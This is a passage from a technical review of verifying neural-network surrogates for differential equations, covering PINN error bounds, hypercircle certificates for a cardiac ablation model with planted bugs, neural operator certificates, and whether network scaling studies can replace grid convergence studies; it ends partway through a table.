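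Hillebrecht and Unger (2022) applied these bounds to PINNs in *Certified machine learning*. Their first test was the damped equation $x' = -2x$ up to $T = 2$, with a network of two hidden layers of four neurons. The bound they computed with the rate $-2$ was only slightly above the true error. With a constant residual, the bound using the Lipschitz constant $L = 2$ would have been about 55 times larger at the final time.

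Their second test was a pendulum on a moving cart. They divided four seconds of motion into 50 intervals and started the network from a separately computed state in each one. The bound stayed above the actual error throughout. The intervals had to be short because the test's parameters allow a Lipschitz constant of about 27. At that value, the bound multiplies an initial error by about 9 over one interval, but by about $10^{47}$ over the full four seconds.

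Hillebrecht and Unger also suggest estimating $L$ from the collocation points, but warn that too few points can give too small a value. The result would then not be a guaranteed bound.

### Growth rates and lower bounds

For a system with several variables, a better constant than $L$ is the fastest rate $\mu$ at which the distance between two solutions can grow. It satisfies

$$\big(f(x)-f(y)\big)\cdot(x-y) \le \mu\,|x-y|^2,$$

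and it can replace $L$ in the error bound. Rotation shows why it helps. If the solutions circle quickly around a point, $f$ changes quickly with position and $L$ is large, but two rotating solutions stay the same distance apart, so the rotation adds nothing to $\mu$.

Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, use $\mu$ for upper bounds and the slowest rate of separation, $\ell$, for lower ones. If the residual is at most $\delta$, then

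$$|e(T)| \ge e^{\ell T}|e(0)| - \delta\,\frac{e^{\ell T}-1}{\ell}.$$

A lower bound on the error can prove that a network is inaccurate. Together, the lower and upper bounds limit how much the upper bound can overestimate the error. The table gives the results of the three tests at the final time.

| System | True error | Lower bound | Upper bound from $\mu$ | Upper bound from $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
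| Nonlinear outward spiral, 2 variables | 0.0386 | 0.0330 | 0.0601 | 22.7 |
| Linear decay at rates from 1 to 10,000, 96 variables | $1.2\times10^{-8}$ | $7.9\times10^{-9}$ | $6.5\times10^{-5}$ | too large to plot |
| Growing oscillation, 2 variables | 0.00057 | no value given | 0.0226 | $5.7\times10^{7}$ |

The spiral's error is known to within a factor of two. For the decaying system, the upper bound is about 5,500 times the true error, because it applies the slowest decay rate to the whole residual.

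For a linear system $x' = Ax$, $\mu$ is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric matrix $(A + A^{\mathsf T})/2$. The eigenvalues of $A$ itself are not a safe substitute. Hillebrecht and Unger write that for any diagonalizable $A$, the largest real part of its eigenvalues can serve as the growth rate without an extra factor, but this is true only if the eigenvectors are perpendicular. A counterexample is

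$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 100 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are negative, yet an error of 1 in the second variable produces an error of 25 in the first before it decays. A bound based on the eigenvalue $-1$ alone would miss this growth. The valid rate $\mu$ is about 48.5, which is safe but very pessimistic. (Their own examples are unaffected.)

The lower bound is often zero. If the network satisfies the initial condition exactly, then $e(0) = 0$ and the right-hand side of the inequality is negative. The size of the residual alone cannot give a better lower bound, because a later part of the residual may cancel the error that an earlier part caused. For linear systems, Huseynov and colleagues therefore use its direction as well:

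$$e(T) = e^{AT}e(0) - \int_0^T e^{A\tau}\,r(T-\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Their lower bound for the decaying system is the largest component of this vector. Since the formula is exact, computing every component would give the error itself, apart from the error of the numerical integration, and adding the resulting vector to the network's output would correct it.

Nonlinear equations have no such exact formula, but a modeller can estimate the error by linearizing the equation around the network's output. Singh, Cao and colleagues (2026) do this for neural operators in *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design*. They take a single step of Newton's method, solving one linear problem in which the derivative of the equation, applied to the unknown error, equals minus the residual. For example, if the equation is $u^2 = 2$ and the network returns 1.4, the residual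 is $-0.04$ and the derivative is 2.8. The estimated error is therefore 0.01429, while the true error is 0.01421.

The estimate is off by an amount proportional to the square of the true error, so the method works well for a network that is already accurate and may fail for a poor one. Singh and colleagues used such estimates to train a correction to the operator. The corrected operators agreed better with finite-element results than uncorrected ones and needed half as many full simulations for training. Like Richardson extrapolation, the method estimates the error but does not guarantee a bound on it.

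### Boundary errors and partial differential equations

Hillebrecht and Unger (2025), in *Prediction error certification for PINNs*, extend their bound to linear partial differential equations that evolve in time. A PINN can now also be wrong at the boundary, and the bound has to include that mismatch and its rate of change. For heat flow along a rod of length 1, $\partial_t u = \kappa\,\partial_{xx}u$, it takes the form

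$$\|e(t)\| \le c\,b(t) + e^{-\kappa\pi^2 t}\,e_0 + \int_0^t e^{-\kappa\pi^2(t-s)}\big(c\,\dot b(s) + \rho(s)\big)\,ds.$$

Here $b$ is the size of the boundary mismatch, $\dot b$ is the size of its time derivative, and $\rho$ is the root-mean-square residual along the rod. The term $e_0$ is the initial error after subtracting a straight line that matches the boundary errors. (The paper gives $c = 2/3$, but equal mismatches at both ends require $c = 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$.)

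In their test, $\kappa = 0.2$, so past residuals fade at a rate of about 2. A constant residual $\delta$ therefore contributes at most about $0.5\,\delta$, however long the simulation runs. Mishra and Molinaro's factor for heat flow does not use this damping and reaches about 1,500 at $T = 10$. The new bound stayed above the PINN's true error. An estimate without the boundary terms would have been far too low.

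Working out the constants by hand is rarely possible for a complicated shape. For slow viscous flow around a cylinder, Hillebrecht and Unger instead approximated the equation on finer and finer meshes and used the values the constants approached. The growth rate was about 0.014, so errors hardly grew over the few units of time they simulated. The bound again stayed above the measured error, although they had to measure that error against a finite-element solution.

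This again requires a form of grid study, this time for the constants. One study is enough for every network trained on the same equation and domain. But the limits are estimates, so the flow result is not a strict guarantee. A proof would also have to show that the constants converge, and it would have to bound the residual everywhere, for example by bound propagation.

### Enclosing the solution between two curves

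A single growth rate for the whole time interval can be very wasteful. Take the logistic equation for a population with limited resources,

$$u' = u\left(1-\frac{u}{2}\right), \qquad u(0) = 0.5,$$

up to $T = 10$. The population rises towards 2. Nearby solutions separate while $u$ is below 1 and approach each other afterwards. For a residual of 0.0001, a Lipschitz constant of 1 gives an error bound of 2.2, which is more than the population ever reaches. If both the solution and the network stay between 0.5 and 2, then $\mu = 0.5$ and the bound is 0.029. The actual effect of a constant residual of this size is an error of only about 0.0001 at the end, because the later damping removes nearly all of the early error.

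Tanaka and Yatabe (2026), in *Learn and Verify*, avoid choosing a rate. They construct two curves around the network's output. The lower curve is a sub-solution: it starts at or below the correct initial value and rises no faster than the equation prescribes at its own height. The upper curve is a super-solution, which satisfies the opposite conditions. In symbols,

$$\underline u' \le f(t,\underline u), \quad \underline u(0) \le u(0), \qquad\quad \overline u' \ge f(t,\overline u), \quad \overline u(0) \ge u(0).$$

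A solution that starts between the curves stays between them. To cross the upper curve from below, it would have to rise faster than the curve at the crossing point, but the equation requires its slope there to be no greater than the curve's. The gap between the curves must still widen where solutions separate, but it can narrow again where they converge.

Their method trains three networks. An ordinary PINN provides the approximate solution, and the other two give the distances from it to the lower and upper curves. These two networks are designed so that each distance stays between 0 and a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. Both are trained to satisfy the inequalities with a small margin, because random training points are unlikely to include the exact point where the violation is worst.

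The program then uses interval arithmetic to check the inequalities at every time. It divides the time interval into about 100 pieces and halves any piece on which the result is undecided. If it finds a definite violation, it rejects the curves. Training the two outer networks took 3 to 15 minutes, while the check usually took a few seconds.

Tanaka and Yatabe tested the method on three equations:

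- For the logistic equation above, 98% to 100% of the attempts succeeded with $\varepsilon = 0.016$, so the enclosure was at most 0.031 wide. With $\varepsilon = 0.008$, the success rate was 13% to 25%, and with $\varepsilon = 0.004$ it was zero.
- For a logistic equation whose growth rate and capacity vary with time, 99% of the attempts with four-layer networks succeeded at $\varepsilon = 0.016$. Six-layer networks succeeded in 41% of attempts and two-layer networks in none.
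- The solution of $u' = t^2 + u^2$ with $u(0)=0$ becomes infinite shortly after $t = 2$. They proved that this happens between 1.9375 and 2.005.

The enclosures are not narrow, and the reference solution for the second problem came from a conventional solver that gives no guarantee, even with its tolerance set to $10^{-12}$. The check is still useful because training often failed. With weak regularization, many of the PINNs for the logistic equation learned a wrong solution, and the check can detect this without a reference solution. A failed check does not prove that the approximate solution is bad, since the problem may lie in the two outer networks.

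All three tests involve a single unknown. With several coupled unknowns, another variable can push the solution across a curve, so the crossing argument works only if the coupling has a suitable form.

### Two fields in place of a stability constant

Dovelos bounds errors for the equation of steady electrical conduction,

$$\nabla\cdot(\sigma\nabla u) = 0,$$

where $u$ is the electric potential and $\sigma$ the conductivity. The application is cardiac pulsed field ablation, in which a strong electric field from an electrode destroys diseased heart tissue. The program that solves the equation has to return two fields:

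- a potential $v$ with the correct values on the electrode and at the grounded boundary;
- a current $F$ that conserves charge exactly and does not flow through insulating walls.

Each field satisfies part of the problem exactly and may be wrong about the rest. If $F = \sigma\nabla v$ everywhere, both are correct. Otherwise, the mismatch $\eta = \|\sigma\nabla v - F\|$ measures the error. The norm is an energy norm: $\|X\|^2$ is the integral of $|X|^2/\sigma$, which is the heat that a current $X$ would generate. A theorem of Prager and Synge, published in 1947, states that

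$$\|\sigma\nabla v - \sigma\nabla u\|^2 + \|\sigma\nabla u - F\|^2 = \eta^2.$$

The function $v - u$ is zero on the electrode and at the ground. The field $\sigma\nabla u - F$ has zero divergence and does not cross the insulating walls. Integration by parts then shows that the two differences in the formula are perpendicular, so the formula follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Neither error can exceed $\eta$, which a program can calculate from $v$ and $F$ alone, without a stability constant. The exact current also lies on a sphere of radius $\eta/2$ around the average of $\sigma\nabla v$ and $F$, which is why the method is known as the hypercircle.

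For example, suppose a rod of length 1 has conductivity 1 in its left half and 3 in its right half, with a potential of 0 at one end and 1 at the other. The exact current is 1.5. If a solver returns the straight line $v = x$ and a current of 1.8, the squared error is 0.5 for $v$ and 0.06 for the current. The squared mismatch equals their sum, 0.56, and can be calculated without the exact answer.

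The two fields also bound the impedance, the ratio of voltage to current. The heat generated by $v$ gives a lower bound, and the heat generated by $F$ gives an upper bound. The distance between these bounds is proportional to $\eta^2$, so the impedance is known much more accurately than the field. For the electrode, a relative mismatch of about $10^{-4}$ gives an interval from 93.9502742 to 93.9502758 ohms.

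A separate checking program computes all the integrals with guaranteed rounding. It reads only the two fields and a written specification of the problem, and never runs the solver. The checker is about 790 lines of code and the specification is 220, according to an earlier paper, *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (Dovelos, 2026). A faster version of the checker takes about a tenth of the solver's time.

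Most solvers return only a potential, so another program has to compute a suitable current, which takes about as much computation as a second solution. The upper bound on the impedance then depends mainly on this program, and it is excellent even for a potential that is zero everywhere except at the electrode. The solver should therefore be judged by the lower bound and $\eta$.

A related approach, the functional majorant, accepts a current that does not conserve charge exactly and adds a penalty for the violation:

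$$\|\sigma\nabla v - \sigma\nabla u\| \le \|\sigma\nabla v - y\| + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}}\,\|\nabla\cdot y\|.$$

Here $y$ is the approximate current, $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest conductivity, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the domain and can be taken as 31.8 mm here. Dovelos obtained $y$ with little computation by averaging $\sigma\nabla v$ between neighbouring cells. On an accurate solution, the first term was about as small as $\eta$, but the penalty was 3,100, compared with 0.10 for the norm of the field. Almost all of the penalty came from two tiny cells at the edge of the electrode. A better choice of $y$ would reduce the penalty, and an exactly conserved current removes it.

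### Five planted bugs

Dovelos planted five one-line bugs in a correct solver and ran each version on three grids. The reported impedances converged steadily as the grids became finer, so all five buggy versions would have passed a grid study, but the checker accepted none of them.

| Planted bug | Reported impedance (ohms) | Certified interval (ohms) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | none | fields rejected |
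| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 | none | fields rejected |
| Tissue and blood conductivities swapped | 136.7 | 88.62–93.98 | value refuted |
| Geometric weight missing from the equation | 0.393 | 40.34–93.98 | value refuted |
| Factor of $2\pi$ missing from the current | 590.0 | 93.90–93.98 | value refuted |

The impedance computed with the insulated boundary is only 0.2% from the true value of 93.95, so an engineer would be unlikely to notice anything wrong. The checker rejected it because the specification requires the potential at the top boundary to be zero, and it was not. In the last case, the interval is narrow because the field was accurate and only the final formula was wrong.

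Code verification, not a grid study, is meant to find such bugs. But code verification tests a program on chosen problems, so it could miss a boundary condition that someone sets wrongly in a later run, whereas the certificate covers the run in use.

Dovelos also checked three solvers that language models had written. One was correct, and the checker confirmed its impedance to within 0.1%. Another crashed. The third did not actually solve the equation and reported an impedance more than a million times too small. Its results still converged under refinement, but the certified interval ran from nearly zero to 93.98 ohms, too wide to support the reported value.

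When the solver is correct, the grid study and the certificate perform more similarly. In the study where the GCI band with a safety factor of 1.25 just missed the true impedance, the certified interval contained it on every mesh. However, a grid study on suitably refined grids estimates the local field more sharply, because the certificate's bound for each small region uses the mismatch $\eta$ of the whole domain. The certificate can therefore be nearly exact for the impedance but loose for the field at one spot.

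### Reduced-order surrogates

The certificate is especially easy to get for surrogates that predict the coefficients of precomputed field patterns. Dovelos computed separate patterns for the potential and the current from conventional solutions. Any combination of the current patterns conserves charge, and the surrogate fixes the boundary values exactly, so every prediction is a valid pair of fields, even if it is inaccurate.

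One surrogate, trained on 17 solutions, took the blood-to-tissue conductivity ratio as its input. A second, trained on 64, also took the electrode length. The certified intervals for the impedance were at most 0.0021% wide in all 18 tests inside the training range, and 0.3% to 25% wide in the 14 tests outside it. All 32 intervals contained the true value. Users can also tell from the growing width that the surrogate is extrapolating badly.

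The conformal intervals were about as narrow inside the training range and contained the true value in 17 of the 18 tests. They failed in all 14 tests outside the range because the method had set their width from 20 or 24 held-out cases inside it, and the errors outside were at least nine times larger than that width allowed.

The one-input network also predicted the impedance directly, as a single number. This prediction was off by 0.02% to 0.9% inside the training range, and the checker refuted it in every test. Calculating the impedance from the predicted potential reduced the error to about 0.0001% or less, so for this surrogate the calculated value is better to use than the direct prediction.

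### A neural operator with small errors and useless bounds

A Fourier neural operator trained on the same 64 solutions did much worse. It predicted the potential and the current at every point of the checker's grid. In one test inside the training range, with 1 volt on the electrode, its median error in the potential was 0.36 millivolts and its largest error was 9 millivolts. Yet the certified intervals for the impedance were at least a thousand times as wide as the impedance itself.

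Small errors in the predicted potential caused the problem, not the bounds. The electric field depends on differences between neighbouring values of the potential, and the grid had cells as thin as one nanometre to resolve the sharp corners of the electrode. If the error differs by 0.1 millivolts between the two sides of such a cell, it creates a false field of 100,000 volts per metre, whereas 1 volt across the electrode's radius of 1.25 mm is only 800 volts per metre. The grid lines ran across the whole domain, so there were thousands of these thin cells, many far from any corner. The impedance calculated from the predicted potential was 98% to 99% too low, which a test score based on the potential would not have revealed.

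Dovelos then changed the training loss, the output mesh and the size of the network. The table gives the widths for 12 tests inside the training range.

| Output mesh | Training loss | Width of the impedance interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original grid | Error at the grid points | 1,000 to 3,500 times the impedance |
| Original grid | Energy of the error | 110 to 220 times the impedance |
| Triangles, without retraining | Error at the grid points | 2.8% to 5.1% |
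| Triangles | Energy of the error | 0.89% to 1.37% |
| Triangles, with twice as many Fourier modes in each direction | Energy of the error | 0.57% to 0.84% |

Changing the mesh made by far the largest difference. The new mesh had 12,911 triangles, with tiny ones only near the corners of the electrode and no long, thin ones. Training then minimized the energy of the error, which is the quantity the certificate measures. Doubling the number of Fourier modes in each direction let the network represent finer detail and brought all 12 intervals below the 1% target. The larger network also trained on more examples, 256 solutions in all, but these probably do not explain the improvement, because they barely changed the smaller network's result.

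Outside the training range, the larger network's intervals were still 0.09 to 42 times the impedance. Inside the range, the practical gain was also small. A prediction and its check took about 1.4 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a conventional solution and its check, but the conventional interval was at least 200,000 times narrower. A certified surrogate would have to save much more time on a larger problem to be worth using.

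### Where the guarantee stops

Dovelos tested one linear, steady, elliptic problem, and the hypercircle theorem relies on all three properties. Similar certificates should exist for some nonlinear materials, such as those whose conductivity rises with the field, because the energy is still convex. Time-dependent equations need other methods, such as the growth-rate bounds. Five bugs and three machine-written programs are also too few to estimate how often such errors occur in practice.

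Every bound in this section requires a known equation, so none of them applies to a world model trained on camera footage.

When the equation is known, the guarantee covers only the solution of that equation. In the earlier paper, Dovelos proved that, in the model, an electrode at 1,000 volts destroys tissue to a depth of 3.50 to 3.75 mm for every ratio of blood to tissue conductivity from 1.7 to 3.75. The result assumes that tissue dies where the field reaches 700 volts per centimetre, but published estimates of that threshold range from 270 to 1,000.

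## Can a study of network size and data replace a grid convergence study?

A study of network size and data can show how much a larger network or more training examples would help, but it can't yet replace a grid convergence study. Researchers train a series of networks, measure the test error of each and fit a curve called a scaling law. The curve looks like the one from a grid study, but theory does not fix its exponents in advance, and training may go well at one size and badly at the next.

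### How the two studies differ

Scaling laws became well known through language models. According to the short history in *Scaling Laws for Physics-Aware ACOPF Surrogate Learning* (2026), early work found power-law trends in test error across several kinds of network. Later work showed that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its parameters, data and training computation increase. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted language-model results with the formula

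$$\text{error} \approx E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the amount of training data. The floor $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. All five constants come from the fit.

| | Grid study | Scaling study |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Grid spacing | Parameters, data and usually training length |
| Rate of improvement | Known from theory and checked against the results | Fitted to the results |
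| What the modeller extrapolates | The computed answer | Usually an average test error |
| Unknown constants | 3 | 5 |
| Limit | The exact solution, if the method is consistent and stable | A floor with several possible causes |

The third row matters most for verification. A grid study extrapolates the computed answer itself, so it needs no correct answer for comparison. A study of network size and data extrapolates the test error, which is an average over cases whose correct answers are already known. To estimate the error for a new input, a modeller would have to extrapolate the networks' predictions for that input, and these can change erratically from one network to the next even when the average error falls smoothly.

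Suppose the correct value is 100 and three networks of increasing size predict 101.2, 99.2 and 100.6. The predictions fall and then rise, so they have no observed order, even though their errors of 1.2%, 0.8% and 0.6% look like steady convergence.

Surrogates also have a variable that language models lack, the size of the physical system. The 2026 power-grid study covers surrogates for optimal power flow, the problem of running generators as cheaply as possible within the grid's limits. It fits a law to model size and data together, and separately measures how violations of those limits change as the grid grows. A law fitted on one grid may not hold on a larger one.

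### What the floor can and cannot mean

For a language model, part of the floor exists because even a perfect model could not predict the next word with certainty. Solver output is normally deterministic, so if a surrogate receives every input that affects the solution, nothing in the data prevents its error from reaching zero.

A floor above zero therefore has some other cause. The network may lack an input, or its architecture may be unable to represent fine detail at any width. Training may leave a similar optimization error at every size. The floor may also be an artefact of the fit, because a term that falls very slowly looks constant over a short range. The fitted value of $E$ does not distinguish between these causes.

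If the study varies only the network size, the error levels off at $E + B/D^\beta$, not at $E$. A surrogate with no true error floor could then seem to have one at 0.3% because every network had the same training set.

If the test data come from the same solver as the training data, the true error would still include the solver's discretization error even if the floor were zero.

### How small changes move the limit

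Three networks are enough to estimate a limit if only the size varies. Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be their errors from smallest to largest, with each network $r$ times as large as the one before. The calculation is Richardson extrapolation applied to errors:

$$q = \frac{e_1-e_2}{e_2-e_3}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln q}{\ln r}, \qquad E = e_3 - \frac{e_2-e_3}{q-1}.$$

If the errors are 1.20%, 0.80% and 0.60% at sizes $N$, $4N$ and $16N$, the changes are 0.40 and 0.20 points, so $q = 2$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and the limit is 0.40%. The table shows the effect of lowering or raising the errors of the smallest and largest networks by 0.05 points each.

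| Errors at $N$, $4N$, $16N$ | Fitted exponent | Limit with fitted exponent | Limit with exponent fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20%, 0.80%, 0.60% | 0.50 | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| 1.15%, 0.80%, 0.55% | 0.24 | −0.075% | 0.30% |
| 1.25%, 0.80%, 0.65% | 0.79 | 0.575% | 0.50% |

A negative error is impossible, yet the three errors in the second row would look normal on a graph. With a known exponent, which grid studies have, the same changes move the limit by only 0.10 points in either direction, as the last column shows.

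Slow improvement makes the problem worse. The formula multiplies the last change by $1/(q-1)$ to find the distance to the limit. For a second-order grid method with halved spacing, $q = 4$ and the multiplier is 1/3. If an error falls as $N^{-0.19}$ and each network is four times as large as the last, $q$ is 1.30 and the multiplier is 3.3. The formula then more than triples any random variation in the last change.

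### Rates that surrogate studies have found

The most regular results come from a study in which the researchers knew the floor exactly. Elasmi, Krumbiegel and Maier (2024), in *Neural Numerical Homogenization Based on Deep Ritz Corrections*, simulated heat flow through materials with very fine structure. They used a coarse finite-element mesh and trained networks to correct its basis functions, the simple shapes from which the method builds its solution. The loss is an energy $\mathcal{E}$, and a conventional linear solver can find its lowest value $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$. The relative error of a correction follows directly:

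$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{E}-\mathcal{E}_{\min}}{|\mathcal{E}_{\min}|}}.$$

For example, if the lowest energy is −2 and the network reaches −1.9998, its error is 1%. The formula also reveals optimization error. One network's error was 1.1% after training with Adam and fell to 0.5% after further training with L-BFGS.

Elasmi and colleagues then trained networks with widths from 16 to 128 and depths of 2, 4 and 8. As the width increased, the error fell roughly as $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of weights, so quadrupling the weights roughly halved the error. The fitted exponents were 0.57, 0.64 and 0.48 for the three depths. Adding weights by increasing the depth reduced the error faster, with exponents between 0.8 and 1.0. The error fell more slowly for the largest networks, which they attribute to optimization error. The mean error was 35% with 404 weights, 1.9% with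 13,000 and 1.0% with 117,000.

Other studies found that size had a much weaker effect. Hao (2026), in *Quantitative Sobolev Approximation Bounds for Neural Operators*, trained Fourier neural operators of eight sizes on the Burgers equation, with five random seeds for each. The number of parameters rose about 370-fold, from 11,633 to 4.3 million, but the best test loss fell only fourfold. The fitted exponent was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.45. Ten times as many parameters would reduce the loss by 21% at the lower end of that interval and by 65% at the upper end.

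Even these figures overstate how well the networks perform. Hao defines the loss as a squared norm, so a fourfold fall in the loss is only a twofold fall in the error. Hao also used the lowest test loss each run reached during training. Someone using the network would have to choose the stopping point without seeing the test set, and might choose a worse one.

Hao had a good reason for not using the final losses. The test loss of each of the two largest networks spiked more than tenfold in four of five runs, while that of the two smallest never did. The final loss was therefore higher for the largest networks than for some smaller ones. The formula $E + A/N^\alpha + B/D^\beta$ can't describe loss that rises with network size, because none of its terms increases as the network grows.

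Training length mattered more than width in Bian and Xie (2026), *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*. They trained small networks on the points an optimization program had already visited and let the program try steps the networks suggested. On 13 test problems in eight variables, networks with 300 training iterations solved six problems at every width, as many as the program solved without a network. With 900 iterations, they solved eight or nine. The two widest networks solved nine each, although one was twice as wide as the other.

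Bian and Xie also ran a test that more closely resembles grid refinement, in which they shrank the region being modeled. A smooth function is closer to a straight line or flat plane in a smaller region, so a suitable polynomial model predicts its slope better there. When the radius shrank about sevenfold, the networks' relative error in the slope fell only from 7.5% to 5.5%. Adding a second hidden layer slightly increased the error at the smallest radius.

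A width study can also show no clear trend. *Neural solutions of coupled ghost and gluon Dyson-Schwinger equations in Landau gauge* (Carmo Terin, 2026) solves two coupled integral equations from particle physics. As the width increased from 24 to 64, the error in the harder of the two functions fell from 0.91% to 0.82%, but not steadily. Carmo Terin concludes that the width scan tests stability but does not establish a law of convergence. Doubling the number of integration points in each direction reduced the error more clearly, from 1.36% to 0.84%. These errors are differences from a conventional solution, which itself changed by about 0.35% on a finer grid, so the comparison could not resolve much smaller network errors.

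*Law-Invariant Operators for Stochastic Mechanics* (Papadopoulos, 2026) trains a surrogate to predict how a beam clamped at both ends bends when its stiffness varies randomly along its length. Increasing the training set from 500 to 9,000 examples reduced the mean error from 1.20% to 0.32%. Papadopoulos also used the surrogate to estimate how often the middle of the beam bends past a certain threshold, which happens about 1.1% of the time. The error in that estimate fell only from 0.32 to 0.20 percentage points, which is still nearly a fifth of the true value.

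Judging by the first and last results alone, the mean error fell as $D^{-0.46}$ and the tail error as $D^{-0.16}$. At those rates, halving the mean error takes about 4.5 times as much data and halving the tail error about 83 times as much, so an engineer concerned with rare failures would learn little from the curve for the mean.

### Discretization error inside a neural operator

A neural operator has a discretization error of its own, which a modeller can measure by refining the grid. Its layers are defined on functions but computed on values at grid points. Each layer of a Fourier neural operator adjusts the low frequencies of its input and then applies a nonlinear activation function at every point. The activation creates new frequencies, some of which may be too high for the grid to represent.

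Squaring is a simple example of a nonlinear step. If the input is $\cos(6\pi x)$, which oscillates three times between 0 and 1, the exact result is

$$\cos^2(6\pi x) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos(12\pi x).$$

The new wave oscillates six times, but a grid of eight points can represent at most four oscillations. At those eight points, $\cos(12\pi x)$ has the same values as $\cos(4\pi x)$. The next layer therefore receives a wave with two oscillations that does not exist in the true result. This effect is called aliasing. On a grid of 16 points, the false wave disappears.

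A network trained on the eight-point grid may learn to compensate for the false wave. On a finer grid the wave is gone but the network still compensates for it, so the output can get worse. This is a plausible reason some of the Fourier neural operators that Sakarvadia and colleagues tested lost accuracy away from their training resolution.

Running a trained network on finer grids brings its output closer to the network's own limit, which may not be the equation's solution. A network that has learned to compensate for aliasing may even be more accurate on its training grid than in that limit.

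The grid does not seem to explain the slow improvement in Hao's study. When Hao repeated all the training on 64 grid points instead of 256, the fitted exponent fell from 0.19 to 0.16, a difference well within the uncertainty.

### Networks inside a conventional solver

Ordinary grid refinement is most useful when a network replaces only part of a solver. Elasmi and colleagues tested a coarse-mesh method on a material with spreading damage, using either exact corrections or corrections from neural networks. Both versions differed from a fine-mesh solution by 0.97%, and from each other by only 0.06%. Nearly all the error came from the coarse method, so a finer mesh would help more than better networks.

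In their model of a battery cell with 48 varying material parameters, the error was 5.17% with exact corrections and 5.29% with the networks. The two coarse solutions differed by 0.71%. The coarse method was again the main source of error, although the networks' share was larger than before.

Refinement takes more work here than in an ordinary grid study because each element of the coarse mesh has its own network, and a new mesh needs new networks. Training the 144 networks in the damage test took 5.6 hours. The fine-mesh solution also has a discretization error. Its elements were the same size as the smallest patches of material, so the 0.97% does not measure the distance from the exact solution.

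A grid study of such a combined solver can miss the network's error completely. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Constitutive Relations from Indirect Observations Using Deep Neural Networks*, analysed a finite-element model in which a network represents an unknown material property. For a one-dimensional problem with smooth solutions, they showed that the error in the property is at most

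$$\frac{a\,\varepsilon_0 + b\,h^2}{\gamma}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the optimization error, $h$ is the element size, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The quantity $\gamma$ measures how much the training solutions differ from one another. If they are nearly alike, $\gamma$ is small and both errors grow.

Suppose the actual error equals this bound, with $a = b = \gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$. For element sizes of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, the errors are 0.0200, 0.0125 and 0.0106. The second change is a quarter of the first, so the observed order is exactly the expected value of 2. Richardson extrapolation removes the $h^2$ term but leaves an error of 0.01 that the grid study does not reveal. Huang and colleagues point out that a finer mesh may not improve the learned model when optimization error dominates.

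### Theoretical limits on learning operators

Some operators have no scaling law of the usual form. Hao cites a theorem by Samuel Lanthaler and Andrew Stuart about Lipschitz operators, whose output changes at most in proportion to a change in their input. For some of these operators, the number of parameters needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows exponentially with $1/\varepsilon$.

If the number of parameters $N$ needed to reach an error $\varepsilon$ grows as $e^{1/\varepsilon}$, the error falls as $1/\ln N$. Going from a million parameters to a trillion then halves the error. Over a short range, this curve is easy to mistake for a power law. A power law fitted through its values at 10,000 and a million parameters has an exponent of 0.088. Extrapolated to a trillion parameters, it gives an error that is 30% of the value at a million, but the true figure is 50%.

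These are worst cases, and many physical problems are easier. Hao derives a much better rate for Lipschitz operators whose inputs have limited size and roughness. For the Burgers test, the theorem gives an error proportional to $1/N$, far better than the trained networks achieved. However, the proof reduces the input to $n$ numbers and assumes that the resources needed to approximate a function of those numbers do not grow with $n$, whereas for general Lipschitz functions they grow exponentially. The theorem therefore appears to need a stronger assumption, and the gap between the theoretical and observed rates is weak evidence that training caused it.

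The amount of data a surrogate needs depends on the intrinsic dimension of its inputs, which is the number of independent ways they can vary. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a study of networks for particle-collision calculations, explains this through the distance between training examples. If $D$ examples are spread evenly over a set of dimension $d$, the typical distance between neighbours is proportional to $D^{-1/d}$. If the error is proportional to that distance, halving the error takes $2^d$ times as many examples, which is 8 times as many for $d = 3$ and 1,024 times for $d = 10$. The error can fall faster for smoother problems.

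*Neural Scaling Laws of Transformer Operator Network* (2026) proves model-size and data scaling laws for one type of neural operator. The rates depend on the smoothness of the operator and on the complexity of its input and output functions. In experiments on the Burgers equation and on the Korteweg–de Vries equation for water waves, the error varied with the amount of data and the intrinsic dimension as predicted. But the theorems give upper bounds, so, like the approximation theorems for PINNs, they can't serve as a formal order of accuracy.

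### When a scaling study counts as evidence

Networks of every size have to be trained equally well. Hao used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data for all eight networks, and only the larger ones became unstable. A different learning rate for those networks might have changed the fitted exponent. For language models, OpenAI researchers advised in 2020 that most extra computing power should go to larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, and attributed part of the disagreement to a learning-rate schedule that OpenAI had not adjusted to the length of each run.

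In a data study where every network makes the same number of passes through its training set, a network with 18 times the data also gets 18 times as many updates. Part of its improvement may therefore come from longer training. To separate the two effects, a modeller can train the small-data networks for longer and check that their errors no longer fall.

The modeller should also train several seeds at each size, since a shift of 0.05 points was enough to make the extrapolated limit negative. The whole fit should be repeated with different selections of runs, as Hao did, and the range of exponents and limits reported. If any of the limits are negative, the floor is still undetermined.

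The quantity of interest must be the one the engineer will use, and it must stay the same throughout the study. Papadopoulos's mean and tail errors improved at very different rates, even though they came from the same networks.

Finally, the fitted law should predict the error of a larger model left out of the fit. The three studies in the table did not make such forecasts, but their published numbers allow a rough version of the test. Each forecast in this test uses a power law without a floor.

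| Study | Results used for the fit | Forecast for the largest case | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao, test loss | Four networks with up to 550,000 parameters | $4.4\times10^{-7}$ at 4.3 million | $1.9\times10^{-7}$ |
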